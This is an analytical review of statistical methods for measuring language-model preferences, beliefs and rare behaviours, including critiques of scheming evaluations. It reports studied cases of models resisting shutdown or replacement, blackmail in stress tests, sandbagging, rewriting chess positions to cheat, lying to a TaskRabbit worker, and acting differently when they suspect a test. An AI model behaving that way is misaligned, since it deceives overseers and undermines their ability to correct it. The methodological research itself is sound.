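Han and colleagues conclude that self-reports don't reliably predict behaviour, but this part of the study is less decisive than it sounds. They found that 24% of the links they tested were significant, whereas about 5% would be significant by chance if no links existed. A link that runs opposite to the human one can still help predict behaviour. The statistical model also estimates links within each language model, across 27 runs that differ only in the default prompt, the degree of randomness and the random seed. A language model with perfectly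 stable risk aversion would show almost the same level in every run, so there would be no correlation to find even if the trait fully governed its behaviour.

Han and colleagues' persona experiment avoids this weakness because it creates large differences in self-reports. They told the models to be agreeable, then tested whether questionnaire answers and behaviour on the sycophancy task could be used to tell that the instruction was present. In the result they highlight, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03, which was indistinguishable from no effect. With other wordings of the persona, the factor for sycophancy was up to 1.4. A persona of high self-control changed the models' questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on how they played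 the card game.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the steering results on the 2x2PL scale, because the two studies gave different instructions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave rules for making the choices they tested, whereas Han and colleagues gave trait words, and the language model had to infer what those words implied for a card game. Being told to be "agreeable" can easily change a model's answers to a questionnaire full of near-synonyms without changing a moral judgement.

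More recent language models also give coherent accounts of themselves. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 of them to rate their usual behaviour on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "emotional" and "logical". The proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, described combinations of traits like those of fictional characters, with the android Data from *Star Trek* among the closest matches. But their claims of precision conflict with known hallucination, their claims of kindness with sycophancy, and their claims of obedience with failures in agentic tasks. Prama and colleagues therefore treat self-ratings as products of the same training that shapes behaviour rather than as neutral measurements of that behaviour.

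None of these studies establishes whether language models with more cautious self-reports also act more cautiously, which a developer choosing between models needs to know. A test would have to compare self-reports and behaviour across models, each under its default settings. With 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and with 22, about 0.42. Related models from one developer would provide less information than the same number of unrelated models, so a convincing test would probably need several dozen.

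## Inferring preferences and beliefs from choices

Researchers can have a language model choose between two outcomes many times, instead of asking it to rate itself. They can then work out what values would produce those choices. They can also use its decisions under uncertainty to estimate how probable it considers an event.

### From choices to values

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a value u and assumes that

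P(A chosen over B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

This is the logistic function of the Rasch model, with a second option in place of the test item. The log-odds of choosing A equal the value of A minus the value of the second option.

Suppose a model chooses A over B in 73% of trials, B over C in 73%, and A over C in 88%. A rate of 73% has log-odds of about 1 and a rate of 88% has log-odds of about 2, so values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C fit all three pairs. Values of 12, 11 and 10 would fit equally well, because the fit depends only on the differences between values.

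Three choice rates do not always fit a single scale. If the model chooses A over C in only 40% of trials, the first two rates still imply that A is two units above C, but the third implies that A is 0.4 units below C. With equal numbers of trials on each pair, the best-fitting single scale predicts rates that each differ from the observed rate by about 19 percentage points.

| Pair | First set of rates | Predicted by 2, 1, 0 | Second set of rates | Predicted by the best single scale |
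| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 73% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| B over C | 73% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| A over C | 88% | 88% | 40% | 59% |

With 100 trials per pair, the mismatch of 2.4 units is more than six standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The same mismatch would be only about two standard errors with ten trials per pair.

The Thurstone model assumes that each option's value varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². The model chooses whichever option has the higher value at that moment, so

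P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the variances are equal, the two rates of 73% predict 89% for the third pair, where Bradley-Terry predicts 88%. It would take thousands of trials to tell these apart. Unequal variances give the Thurstone model more freedom, but the option with the higher mean still wins more than half the time, so the 40% doesn't fit this model either.

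Neither model can distinguish a weak preference from a noisy choice, because doubling every value and the noise leaves the choice rates unchanged. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that weigh several kinds of payoff. Their choices show how much of one payoff they would give up for another, but not the overall scale of the weights.

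Fitted values are more useful than a table of choice frequencies because they predict choices nobody has tested. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model has only 499 free values, so a researcher can test a small share of the pairs and predict the rest. The values also predict choices among more than two options. If the language model could choose any of A, B and C, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry would predict rates of 67%, 24% and 9%. This assumes that adding C doesn't change the ratio between the rates for A and B, one of the properties that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests.

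### Utility Engineering

The best-known application to language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They fitted a Thurstone model to choices by 23 language models among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and required the answer "A" or "B". They generally ran each prompt ten times and averaged the results over both orders of the options.

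The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Fitted values also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

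The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same value as one life in another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such a ratio depends heavily on the slope a. If a is 0.2 for both countries on the Bradley-Terry scale, saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.46 to the value. A model that chose one country's citizens over an equal number of the other's in 61% of trials would then have an exchange rate of ten to one. A large ratio can therefore result from a slight national bias combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives saved.

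### Rewording and the option to abstain

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with prompts in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and option labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The fitted values correlated strongly across these versions, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable but weaker evidence about fine distinctions. Even a correlation of 0.95 would leave typical discrepancies of about 30% of the overall spread in values. Because the outcomes include things as different as kayaks and asteroids, discrepancies of that size could easily change the order of the countries.

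Allowing the model to abstain has a larger effect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from the same countries. The model favoured some countries over others when it used a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose the neutral midpoint for every pair when it used a five-point scale.

This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a strong preference between nationalities, but it doesn't rule out bias. A model might have learned to give the neutral answer whenever it is available and still favour some countries when it has to choose. A more informative test would keep the neutral answer and vary the number of people each option saves. If GPT-4o then saved ten Americans rather than one Japanese person, the exchange rate would fail to predict its choice.

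Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that abstention matters for values as well as nationality. They asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons.

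The agreement between abstract and practical rankings also depended on whether models could abstain. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could abstain only in the abstract comparisons. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues exclude these neutral answers from the rankings, so the near-zero correlations are partly due to how few choices were left.

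### What averaging over orders can and cannot remove

Language models sometimes choose the option labelled "A" whatever it contains. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model does this when it is indifferent but has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled "A". It took the money regardless of order when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split between the options, and this improved the fitted values' predictions of held-out choices for a wide range of models.

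The reply works well for a model that is either indifferent or decisive. In between, averaging over orders shrinks the preference, just as pooling scenarios shrinks an odds ratio. Suppose that the first position adds k to an option's log-odds:

log-odds of choosing the first option = u_first − u_second + k

If A's value is 1 higher than B's and the position effect k is 2, the model chooses A in 95% of trials when A comes first and in 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which has log-odds of 0.45 instead of 1. If the position effect varies between pairs, the shrinkage also varies and distorts the whole scale.

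Estimating k along with the values avoids the problem if the equation holds. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of hospital management, includes such a term and checks whether its model predicts choices better than presentation order alone.

Averaging can't remove inconsistency among choices made within a single order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models choose between items in four sets of 50, including jokes, cities and potential victims of a runaway car. They tested a property of every single-scale model in which all options have the same independent noise: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

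Even with the wording and order fixed, every combination of model and task violated this property more than chance would explain. For example, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The property doesn't always hold in Mazeika and colleagues' version of the Thurstone model, because the variances can differ between options. For example, if options A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, A is chosen over B 60% of the time, B over C 92% of the time, and A over C 69% of the time. The property requires the last rate to be at least 92%. Failing the general test therefore doesn't rule out their model, but a true cycle like the one in the car dilemma does. Cycles may also be more common among 50 similar victims than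 among outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each choice. Suppose it uses A > B > C in 46% of trials, C > A > B in 27%, and B > C > A in 27%. It chooses A over B in 73% of trials, B over C in 73%, and A over C in only 46%, although each ordering is consistent. No ordering contains more than two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any such mixture the rates of these three choices can add up to at most 200%. In the earlier example with 40%, they add up to 206%, which a mixture can't explain.

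In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single scale. The number of orderings is less certain. One estimate was 4.89, close to the maximum of five that the analysis allowed, and in simulations the method was less reliable with five orderings than with four or fewer. Several models also seemed to have multiple orderings of cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some orderings and 41st in another, which looks more like confusion about Denver's population than evidence of multiple sets of values.

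### A good fit without a preference

The city comparisons also show why a good fit isn't enough to establish a preference. If a model answers them consistently, the Bradley-Terry equation fits well, but the resulting scale represents the model's beliefs about the cities' populations, not its preferences among the cities. Similarly, a scale fitted to choices between outcomes may represent the preferences of a character that the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted values to the choices of a Llama model playing American politicians, and the results were plausible for those politicians. The values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump.

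If fitted values represent motives, they should influence behaviour outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models, whose fitted values predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. The entries formed 8,400 pairs, each with one entry for an outcome the model valued highly and one for an outcome it valued little.

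Judges who didn't know the promised outcomes preferred the entry written for the high-value outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have written better entries, since those written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons. The models also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

This is strong evidence against using these values to predict effort, but weaker evidence that the preferences don't exist. A conscientious translator works equally hard for two charities but may still prefer to donate to one of them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' donation advice did follow their measured preferences. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real.

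### Inferring a belief

A model that declines to screen a patient for kidney disease may think the disease is unlikely, or it may dislike unnecessary tests. Smolin and Wilder try to isolate the belief by asking about the same unknown in many ways. The unknowns are whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which version of a survey experiment will produce the higher average result.

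Nine language models answered 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in each domain. Three prompts asked how probable the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. For example, one told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10%, and another offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. A model that maximises its expected score would use a threshold of 10% for both.

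Smolin and Wilder give each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1, and each decision prompt j its own response curve:

log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j log[z/(1 − z)], with β_j > 0

The model acts half the time when z is at the threshold where the right-hand side equals zero. The model's stated probability has an expected value of z, which fixes the scale. All answers are assumed to be independent given z.

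Since z is unknown, the likelihood of a case's answers is an average over every possible belief:

∫ P(z) × Pr(answer 1 | z) × … × Pr(answer 16 | z) dz

Smolin and Wilder calculate this integral by quadrature, evaluating the expression at 128 chosen values of z and taking a weighted sum. They estimate the curves and the distribution P(z) from one set of cases. For a new case, they use some of the answers to find the posterior for z, then use that posterior to predict the other answers.

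To illustrate the procedure, suppose there are three possible beliefs, all equally probable at the start. Suppose also that each curve has a slope of 2 and the instructed threshold, and that the model declines to screen at both the 10% and 20% thresholds.

| Belief | Chance of declining at 10% | Chance of declining at 20% | Posterior | Chance of screening at 33% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 84% | 96% | 5% |
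| 30% | 6% | 25% | 4% | 42% |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 0.2% | 80% |

Averaging the last column over the posterior gives a 6% chance that the model will recommend screening at a threshold of 33%. Before the two answers, the prediction was 42%.

For highly capable models, Smolin and Wilder's predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Their squared error was 60% to 90% lower than that from always predicting the average answer, but any score that separated sicker-looking patients from healthier ones would beat that baseline. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on two domains and two ways of posing the decision, then predicted decisions posed a third way in the third domain. The reduction in error was still roughly 60% to 80% for the most capable models. Adding a second latent variable or more flexible curves hardly improved the predictions.

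For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the ranking accuracy above chance. A researcher who only wants to predict these models' decisions in similar cases could therefore just ask for a probability. The full analysis is more useful for learning how a model turns a belief into a decision. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent instruction, while GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed thresholds.

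These thresholds depend on the probabilities the model states, so a model that exaggerated every probability would appear to use higher thresholds than it does. Acting is always option "A" in the kidney and Werewolf prompts, so any habit of choosing "A" would lower the estimated thresholds.

The inferred belief also depends partly on the particular run of the model. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Predictions were generally better when the known answers and the predicted ones came from the same line of reasoning.

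Good predictions don't guarantee that z responds to evidence as a belief should. A model that judged every patient by age alone would give predictable answers, but would ignore a negative kidney test. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the correct belief is known. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that each button is the biased one. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 finally chose had an average probability of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

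## Rare behaviour, tuned environments and transfer to ordinary use

Estimating a rate or a sensitivity is difficult when the behaviour never occurs. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. A count of zero gives an upper bound on the rate, but a regression can't show what lowers a rate that is already zero. They therefore modified the environments until some unsanctioned behaviour appeared. Sometimes a couple of changes were enough, and sometimes they tried about a dozen or rewrote large parts of the scenario. Many pairs of model and environment still produced none.

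### How tuning creates false effects

This process risks circular analysis, which means selecting a case because it shows an effect and then using the same results to measure the effect. Suppose a researcher writes 20 variants of a scenario that threatens a model with replacement, and runs each 20 times. If the true rate of unsanctioned behaviour is 5% in every variant, the expected count is one occurrence per variant. Some variants will have more by chance, and the highest count among the 20 will average about 3.1, or 16% of runs. If the researcher runs that variant again, its expected rate is still 5%. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean.

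Suppose the researcher deletes the threat from the best variant and runs 20 new trials. The observed rate drops from about 16% to about 5%. The threat appears to have multiplied the odds by 3.5, although it had no effect. Larger samples reduce this error. With 200 trials per variant, the best one's observed rate would be only about 8%.

Larger samples don't help when a high rate comes from lucky wording. A model's behaviour can depend on incidental details, such as a name or the order of two emails. Suppose that such details shift the log-odds of the behaviour by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, around a typical rate of 5%. The variant with the highest rate out of 20 then has a true rate of about 25%, which new trials will confirm. But deleting the threat also changes the text, which may undo the lucky combination of details. If it does so completely, the rate typically falls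 back to about 5%, and the threat seems to have multiplied the odds by more than six. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a researcher who tuned a scenario in this way could easily mistake the fall for evidence of self-preservation.

### Safeguards and fresh data

Their main safeguard was to test each modification on randomly drawn settings of the 12 factors. They looked for changes that raised the behaviour's average rate across settings, instead of perfecting the one setting they thought most likely to produce it. They also drew the language models at random to avoid fitting the environments to one model's quirks.

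The researchers concede that drawing the likely settings more often is a weakness. With a goal conflict in three quarters of trials, a modification that adds 8 points to the rate of unsanctioned behaviour only when there is a conflict raises the average by 6 points. One that adds 8 points only when there is no conflict raises it by 2. Tuning favours the first kind, so the environments may end up with too little unsanctioned behaviour in the rarer settings. For goal conflict, this bias exaggerates the effect the researchers expected to find.

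Järviniemi and colleagues don't consider this a major limitation, and their results partly support that view. Action efficacy, which they drew even less evenly, had only small effects, so uneven draws don't produce large effects by themselves. This result is less reassuring for goal conflict, because goal conflict takes up more of a scenario and gives the modifications more text to interact with.

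A cleaner design would draw the settings evenly during tuning. The researcher would then freeze the environment, discard the tuning trials and collect fresh ones. Fresh trials address chance results from sampling, but the effect could still depend on how an edit happened to be worded. Checking for that requires several independently written versions of each edit, along with control edits of similar length that leave the threat in place. Measuring the effect on language models not used in the tuning would also help.

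Another correction requires a record of the abandoned variants. If a researcher fits a hierarchical model to all 20 variants in the first example, the model will pull the best variant's estimate most of the way back to 5%, because the variants differ no more than would be expected by chance.

Judges also need to be tested on data that wasn't used to tune them. *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a forum post about tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals), describes a judge whose instructions the researchers revised three times on one set of transcripts. They then tested it on 35 other hand-labelled transcripts, and it agreed with every label. This procedure is sound, but 35 agreements are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%, and only one person did the labelling.

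Earlier in the project, a scoring bug had produced its strongest result. OpenAI's o1 seemed to scheme 40 percentage points more often when told that it was in use than when told that it was being tested, but the scoring program was counting an empty file supplied by the scenario as a violation. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and the gap fell to zero after the correction. When researchers follow up their most striking result, they are more likely to pick one produced by a bug or by chance.

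### Anecdotes and missing controls

Tuning an environment is more defensible when the researcher reports it and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on scheming has often relied on anecdotes instead. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Enthusiasm for that work faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

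Their main example of an anecdote is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be blind. Accounts often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Without the full prompts, nobody can tell how much encouragement the model had. Even with them, a single story doesn't show how many attempts ended differently.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing or inadequate controls. One study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) compared models told to answer certain questions wrongly with models told to answer correctly. The difference could just show that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating, but the study's definition also covered unexpected moves,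 which may just be bad ones.

When a model is told both to finish a task and to let itself be shut down, one suggested control is to give it equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as much between the desserts, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of self-preservation.

A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies accepts most of this criticism where the aim is to measure a propensity, because anyone can produce a propensity by instructing a model to show it, but argues that controls matter less in red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, where a single case is enough. The researcher also rejects the suggestion that the blackmail study admitted only reluctantly to being contrived, since it was openly presented as a stress test.

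This defence doesn't answer the criticism of propensity claims. The blackmail result can't show how often models would blackmail someone, because the researchers searched for a scenario in which it would happen. Järviniemi and colleagues, who cite the criticism as an influence, supply the missing comparisons with their factor design. They acknowledge that this doesn't make a tuned scenario typical of ordinary use.

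### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Tuning makes a rare behaviour common enough to study by changing the situation. To study the original situation, a researcher can instead leave the prompts unchanged and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in response to that prompt. If the behaviour is a particular answer, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, even if the answer would appear only once in a million runs.

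They convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper limit and tends to infinity as p approaches 1, so no forecast can exceed 100%. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, they find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, by setting S to 1/n:

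ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. The straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds, and the first two rows come from a test on 1,000 prompts.

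| Share of prompts at least this risky | −log₁₀ p | Probability of the behaviour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

No prompt in the test would have produced the behaviour even once in a few hundred runs, but a deployment with a million prompts should include one that produces it in about one in 15 runs.

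Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among up to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time.

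A second experiment is closer to measuring propensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts. When no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer the more probable one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability in the larger set of prompts were off by 14 percentage points on average. Forecasts of how often a system prompt would make it the more probable answer were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the normal distribution. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect its behaviour on more open-ended tasks.

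All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the method can fail even when this assumption holds. The line may bend beyond the test data, as it does if the scores follow a normal distribution. Or the riskiest prompts may be of a kind too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, a test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, and without one, the test scores contain no information about these prompts. A deployment with a million prompts will include about ten of them.

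Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, taking p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models they tested. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest p among 2,050 and underestimated it by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it involved forecasting for a set only about eight times as large as the original. Forecasting from a few thousand test prompts to billions of real ones is a much larger extrapolation.

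Their remedy is to train the language model itself until the forecasts become accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and typically by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. It could help a developer who can change the model, but not someone who wants to know the propensities of a model already in use.

The forecasts also need a value of p for every test prompt, which takes a lot of computation to obtain when many different replies would count as the behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured compliance directly on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always took its most probable continuation, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 random replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. The 74% figure requires an extremely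 accurate judge, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if the model never complied.

Importance sampling needs fewer replies. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and draw k replies x from this version. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less probable it is under the original model:

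estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x)/P_unsafe(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each is 0.0002 times as probable under the original model. The estimate is half of 0.0002, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, a researcher would see no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

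On Angell and colleagues' benchmarks, this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If the original model has a way of complying that the unsafe version rarely uses, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change p by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. However, they report that estimates for many requests, taken together, gave good forecasts for new requests.

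### Evaluation awareness

A forecast from test prompts is accurate for ordinary use only if the model treats tests and ordinary use alike. Järviniemi and colleagues searched models' written reasoning for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They counted both firm beliefs and passing suspicions. GPT-5, acting as the judge, flagged 46% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 transcripts it checked and 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The few it flagged from other developers' models were false positives or ambiguous. The researchers left out models whose reasoning they couldn't consistently read.

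As an email assistant, Haiku 4.5 often voiced some suspicion of a test, both where its rate of unsanctioned behaviour was highest and where it was lowest. It did so in 96% of the checked transcripts from the scenario where it behaved this way in 89% of trials, and in 85% of those from the two leaking scenarios, where the rate was 0.03%. In the email-drafting scenario, where goal conflict had the largest effects, the three Claude 4.5 models voiced suspicion in only 6% to 19% of transcripts. Voiced suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain most of those effects, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

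None of this shows how suspicion affects behaviour. It could make a model more careful, or lead it to treat the scenario as fiction in which nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues considered adding suspicion to their regression, but found that their data didn't provide strong evidence either way. They had randomised the factors but not suspicion itself. Goal conflict, for example, made both suspicion and unsanctioned behaviour more likely, so comparing suspicious trials with unsuspicious ones would mix the effect of suspicion with the effects of whatever caused it.

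Randomly telling the model whether it is in a test avoids that problem. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* gave models a memo saying they were either under evaluation or in production. After the correction to the scoring program, it found no statistically significant difference in covert misbehaviour. Models voiced awareness of being tested in 60% to 87% of runs with an explicit memo about monitoring, but in 0% to 40% with a mundane note about quality checks, based on only ten runs per model. The rate evidently depends heavily on how openly the scenario indicates a test.

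This is better evidence than a comparison of suspicious and unsuspicious transcripts, but a model whose memo says it is in production may still suspect that it is being tested. And if covert misbehaviour almost never occurs under either memo, any difference between the two rates must be small.

### From test rates to rates in use

Even if a model ignores the difference between tests and ordinary use, the average rate in a test isn't the rate in use. The rate in use is

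Σ w × r, summed over kinds of situation

where w is a situation's share of real traffic and r is the rate of the behaviour in it. Experiments with constructed scenarios estimate r for a few kinds of situation and provide no information about w. The overall rate of 21% in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues reflects how often they chose to include goal conflicts and threats. They acknowledge that there is no canonical way to make that choice.

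Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations that resemble a tuned scenario and in 0.01% of ordinary ones. If one conversation in 100,000 resembles the scenario, a million conversations will contain about two incidents in situations like the scenario and 100 in ordinary ones. Training that eliminated the behaviour only in situations like the scenario would then prevent about 2% of incidents. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled the scenario, the same training would prevent about two thirds.

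Comparing test results directly with real traffic would mean applying the same judge to both and reweighting the test results to match the mix of situations in use. If the behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, a developer would have to examine about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about a million to estimate the rate to within 20%. The judge would also need a false-alarm rate well below one in 10,000 for most of the flagged cases to be real.

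Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment with toxic prompts partly resembles ordinary use, since real users wrote the prompts. But the researchers generated new replies to them, and drew the test prompts and the prompts standing in for deployment from the same collection. The experiment therefore shows how well a forecast extends to more prompts of the same kind, but not whether a rate from a constructed scenario carries over to real use.

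Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier usage or a small trial release, which would give realistic initial values of w. Those values can become outdated as users find new applications or adapt their prompts to get around refusals. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use, so that the developer can update the forecast as traffic changes.

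## How modelling assumptions shape the estimate

More trials narrow an interval only if they provide information about the unknown quantity. A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable if each of its values gives a different set of probabilities for the possible results, so that unlimited data would determine its value. When a parameter isn't identifiable, the researcher has to change the experiment or add an assumption.

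### What more data can settle

If every scenario with a threat also has a goal conflict, and the other scenarios have neither, the data can determine only the sum of the two effects in the regression, c₁ for the threat and c₂ for the goal conflict. A Bayesian analysis still gives an estimate for the threat alone. If the sum is known to be exactly 1 and each effect has a Normal(0, 1) prior, the posterior for c₁ has a mean of 0.5 and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.9, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.4 to 6.6. More trials would not change this interval. A researcher who was confident that goal conflicts hardly matter, and gave c₂ a prior standard deviation of 0.1, would get a posterior mean of 0.99 for c₁ from the same data.

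The usual sign of this problem is a posterior that stays wide as trials accumulate and moves when the prior changes. The remedy here is to vary the two features independently, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their 12 factors, but other unknowns need different remedies.

| Unknown | What would settle it |
| --- | --- |
| Rate of a behaviour on a fixed set of prompts | More trials on those prompts |
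| Average effect of a threat across scenarios | More scenarios |
| Separate effects of features that always occur together | Trials that vary them independently |
| Whether low interference with shutdown reflects weak self-preservation | Situations in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour |
| Strength of a preference relative to noise in the choices | An assumption about the noise |

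Smolin and Wilder's belief scores also depend on an assumption, namely that the probability of acting rises with the belief. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode arbitrary behaviour if the curves linking it to the answers could take any shape. With 16 yes-or-no answers, for example, one could choose a number whose 16 binary digits are the answers. That number would fit perfectly without explaining anything. The assumption can be tested, because predictions will be poor if a language model's answers don't share a common ordering of the cases.

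They also tested whether the inferred belief captures all of the model's information about whether a patient has kidney disease. If it does, the model's decisions should provide no further information about the patient's true condition once the belief is known. For capable models, the decisions added little information beyond the belief.

Motives are hard to separate from faulty planning. Suppose that a language model shares a pool with another player and can take 10 units now and leave nothing, or take 6 now and 8 later. A selfish agent that plans ahead would take the 6, for a total of 14. If the model takes the 10, an analyst who assumes perfect planning must attribute the choice to the model's preferences, perhaps inferring a wish to deprive the other player. An analyst who assumes that the model gives later units less weight can explain the choice by ordinary selfishness, provided that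 a later unit is worth less than half a present one.

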